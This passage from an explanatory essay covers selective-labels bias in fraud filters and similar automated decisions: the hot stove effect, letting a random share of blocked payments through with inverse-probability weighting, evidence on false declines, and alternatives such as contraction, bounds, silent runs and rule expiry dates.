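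Pombal and colleagues tested this on more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, retraining the filter over four monthly rounds. They kept the original labels so they could compare the apparent error rate with the real one. The share of honest applicants that the filter flagged roughly tripled. Among older applicants, it rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent, but a bank relying on the contaminated labels would have estimated it at 5 per cent. Dropping the oldest training data seemed to narrow the gap between the apparent and real rates, but it widened the difference between age groups.

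### The hot stove effect

A seller with perfectly accurate accounts can make the same kind of mistake by avoiding whatever went badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They show that such caution, often attributed to temperament, can come from the ordinary habit of repeating what has succeeded.

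Suppose a seller starts to get orders from a new country. Each order earns 3 dollars or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1 dollar. If the seller blocks an order, it earns nothing and doesn't learn whether the order would have made money. The seller keeps a running total of its profit from the country, starting at zero, and blocks the country for good once the total falls below zero.

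Let *q* be the probability that the total ever falls 1 dollar below its present level. Half the time, the next order loses 1 dollar and this happens at once. Otherwise the total rises by 3, and it must then fall by 4 to end up 1 dollar below where it was. It can fall only 1 dollar at a time, and each of these falls has the same probability *q*, so all four happen with probability *q*⁴. This gives

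*q* = 1/2 + *q*⁴/2

One solution is *q* = 1, but it can't be right here because the orders make money on average, so the total may climb and never come back. Factoring out that solution leaves *q*³ + *q*² + *q* = 1, so *q* is about 0.544.

About 54 per cent of such sellers will therefore end up blocking a profitable country, most of them after the first order, which loses money half the time. If sellers blocked the country only after losing 5 dollars overall, the probability of blocking a profitable one would be *q*⁵, or about 5 per cent.

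Every seller who gives up under the original rule has accounts that show a loss of exactly 1 dollar. An auditor would probably agree with the decision, and no later order can show it was wrong. The opposite mistake corrects itself. If each order earned 1 dollar or lost 3, a seller who was lucky at first would keep accepting orders and eventually see the total fall below zero. Denrell describes this asymmetry in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends it to learners who cut back on an option that looks bad without abandoning it. A seller who accepts one order in ten from the country still gets evidence, but ten times more slowly.

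Blocking may also make old knowledge less useful. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision-maker whose information becomes more precise with each acceptance and returns to a baseline after a rejection. Past rejections can then affect later decisions even if the opportunities are as good as before.

This is how missing evidence keeps a protective rule in place. The server repair logs also lacked results for repairs that the old policy never tried. If someone deletes a wrong lesson that an agent has learned, the agent's stored runs can produce the same lesson again.

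### Letting a random share through

The owner of a filter can estimate how many of its flags are wrong by letting some flagged payments through at random. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 payments and the owner lets through a random 100. Two months later, cardholders have disputed 60, and the other 40 have proved legitimate. Each flagged payment had a 1 per cent chance of passing, so each one that passed gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and stands for 100 flagged payments. An estimated 40 × 100 = 4,000 of the 10,000 flags were therefore wrong. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

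With only 100 payments, the estimate is rough. The standard error of the honest share is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or 0.049, which corresponds to 490 payments. The 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 3,000 to 5,000. To halve that range, the shop would have to let through 400 payments and accept about 240 frauds instead of 60.

The filter can still be worth keeping even if it wrongly blocks an estimated 4,000 payments. If a fraud costs the shop 80 dollars and an honest sale earns it 10, blocking saves money whenever more than about 11 per cent of the blocked payments are fraudulent, and here 60 per cent are. But the sample may show that the rule is too broad. Suppose 32 of the 100 sampled payments came from regular customers travelling abroad, and only 2 of those, or 6 per cent, were fraudulent. That is below the break-even point, but the true rate for travellers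 could be as high as 21 per cent, so the shop should let more of their payments through before it changes the rule.

Manapat explains how Stripe used this method, which it adapted from research on choosing online advertisements. He invented the figures for his talk. In the simplest version, Stripe passes 5 per cent of the payments it would otherwise block and gives each a weight of 20. In his example, 900,000 out of a million payments score below the threshold, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. Of the other 100,000, Stripe passes 5,000, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. With a weight of 20 each, these 4,000 represent 80,000 frauds, so the filter catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89 per cent.

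The weights matter just as much in training. Without them, high-scoring frauds would make up only 4,000 of the 14,000 frauds in the training data, or 29 per cent instead of 89, and the next model would learn too little about the fraud that the current one blocks.

Passing 5 per cent of payments regardless of score is wasteful, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent and passing it would reveal little. Stripe instead passes more payments near the threshold, where its predictions are least certain, and very few at the top. Manapat suggests treating this as a budget for deliberate fraud losses, such as 10,000 dollars a month. For every payment, the program records the score, the probability of passing and whether it passed or blocked the payment.

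Engineers can then use the same records to compare different thresholds. In Manapat's smallest example, four payments got through:

| Score | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 5 | Fraud |

A threshold of 50 blocks a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so 56 per cent of the blocks are correct. A threshold of 62 blocks only the last payment, which is fraud, so 100 per cent are correct. Both thresholds catch five sixths of the fraud by weight, so 62 is better. Four payments are too few for a real decision, but the calculation is the same for millions.

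The estimates become unstable when the chance of letting a payment through is very low. If Stripe passes one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest score, each one that gets through has a weight of 10,000. Manapat says the company's first chart of the filter's performance over a moving 90-day window jumped around as such payments entered and left the window. A thief may also try the same card ten times in a row, and ten linked payments provide much less information than ten separate ones, so the program should pass or block the whole checkout session.

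The customer's bank can also refuse a payment that the filter passes. Such a payment has no outcome either, so the sample covers only payments that the bank accepts.

### Evidence on false declines

Few public figures show how often filters block honest payments, and the ones here come from Stripe, which sells a filter called Radar. Stripe's 2023 article *How we built it* puts Radar's false declines at 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments and fraud at about one payment in 1,000. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about as many honest payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be honest. That share would be lower if Stripe's fraud rate leaves out the fraud that Radar stops, but Stripe doesn't explain how it measured either rate.

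Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* gives the example of a filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate payments, ten times the number of fraudulent ones. Stripe acknowledges that the rate of such false declines is hard to measure, because a business doesn't always know why a customer abandoned a purchase. Customers refused at the checkout often don't try again, so counting complaints will miss many of them.

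Changing a rule provides more direct evidence. Many businesses refuse any payment with a wrong security code, the three or four digits printed on the card. In McKenzie's interview *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* (2025), Stripe's Emily Sands describes a version of this rule that lets the payment through if Radar's other signals suggest low risk, since honest customers also mistype the code. She says the change raised the share of successful payments by 1.3 percentage points without increasing fraud.

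This is hard to reconcile with a false decline rate of 0.1 per cent, because relaxing one rule can't recover more legitimate payments than the filter blocks. The 0.1 per cent may cover only the model's decisions and leave out rules that businesses switch on. If so, a business that looks only at the model's error rate could miss most of its false declines.

### When another failure would cost too much

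Random exceptions suit payments because one mistake usually costs little. The seller in the earlier example could start again with a fresh total after giving up. With up to three retries, the chance of blocking the country for good falls from *q* (54 per cent) to *q*⁴ (about 9 per cent). Each failed attempt costs only 1 dollar. But no company could justify letting one robotaxi in a hundred drive on after hitting a pedestrian to see what happens. A bank would be reluctant to release a suspicious transfer of 2 million dollars. It could limit the exceptions to transfers under 50 dollars, but the results might not apply to large ones.

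Human review is the most obvious alternative. A reviewer who phones the customer may learn something new, but one who reads the same data as the filter can only offer an opinion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' consistent judgements to make up for missing outcomes. This works if the experts are right, but if they all wrongly distrust foreign cards, their agreement will reinforce the filter's mistake.

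Guesses should at least stay separate from observed outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) keeps them separate when evaluating predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the patient's outcome. It applies standard accuracy measures to cases with certain outcomes and compares predictions for the uncertain ones with experts' guesses of what would have happened.

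*The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a shop assigns flagged payments to reviewers at random, and one reviewer passes 60 per cent while another passes 30. The first reviewer's cases will include outcomes for many payments that the second would have refused. The outcomes of payments that every reviewer refuses are still unknown.

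Engineers usually can't recover the missing outcomes by reweighting old records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this fails when past decisions depended on something nobody recorded, such as a customer's tone on the phone. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if a filter blocked every payment above a fixed threshold, those payments had no chance of passing, so the weight for each would be 1 divided by 0.

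Simulation replaces the missing outcomes with predicted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes extrapolation, in which a model trained on accepted applicants estimates the risk of the rejected ones. This requires assumptions about how the two groups are related, and the accepted cases alone can't confirm them. Simulation is more reliable for physical questions. A test track with a dummy can show whether a car drags someone, because the testers know where the dummy is. But a programmer decides whether a simulated customer is honest, so the simulation can't show whether a real blocked customer was.

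A more cautious approach is to calculate a range. Without any exceptions, the number of honest payments among 10,000 blocked ones could be anything from 0 to 10,000. If 30 per cent of payments just below the threshold are fraudulent, and higher scores never mean lower risk, at most 7,000 of the blocked payments can be honest. Valdrighi and colleagues train their model against the worst case within such ranges. In their simulated lending experiments, the model performed almost as well as one trained on every outcome. The result depends on good limits, because a range of 0 to 100 per cent for each applicant would be correct but too wide to be useful.

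A shop can also run a new rule without acting on it and record which payments it would have blocked. The payments still go through, so their outcomes show how many honest customers the rule would have refused. The new rule doesn't stop any fraud during the test. Radar has a faster version that applies a proposed rule to past payments. McKenzie's past sales were useful in a similar way when thieves were testing stolen cards in his software shop, using Hotmail addresses with six random digits. He had sold about 8,000 copies to legitimate customers, none of whom had such an address, so he could treat orders from these addresses as suspicious with little risk to honest buyers.

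A silent run works much better for adding a rule than for removing one. If the new rule is more lenient, the run shows how many more payments it would accept but not whether they are fraudulent, because the old rule still blocks them. A company that relies on silent runs can therefore find evidence for adding rules but not for dropping them, so its rules will tend to accumulate.

An expiry date removes a rule unless somebody renews it. Stripe's *Checkout fraud* warns that rules need continual maintenance as attacks change, and Sands argues against leaving broad fixed rules in place because they may later block good customers. A rule that works can become harmful because thieves adapt to it. Once they notice that a shop refuses Hotmail addresses with six digits, they will choose other addresses, and the rule will then catch only honest customers.

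The expiry date alone provides no evidence about whether the rule is still needed. Nor is an absence of that kind of fraud since the rule took effect enough reason to renew it, because the record would look the same whether the rule had stopped all the thieves or the thieves had left. An engineer could let 1 per cent of the blocked payments through, then 10 per cent, and remove the rule only if disputes stay low. This has to be gradual because disputes can take two months to arrive, so a sudden removal could let through two months of fraud before anyone noticed. For a rule that keeps a car stationary after it hits a person, the expiry date should trigger new tests on a closed track, and the rule should stay in force until the results are in.
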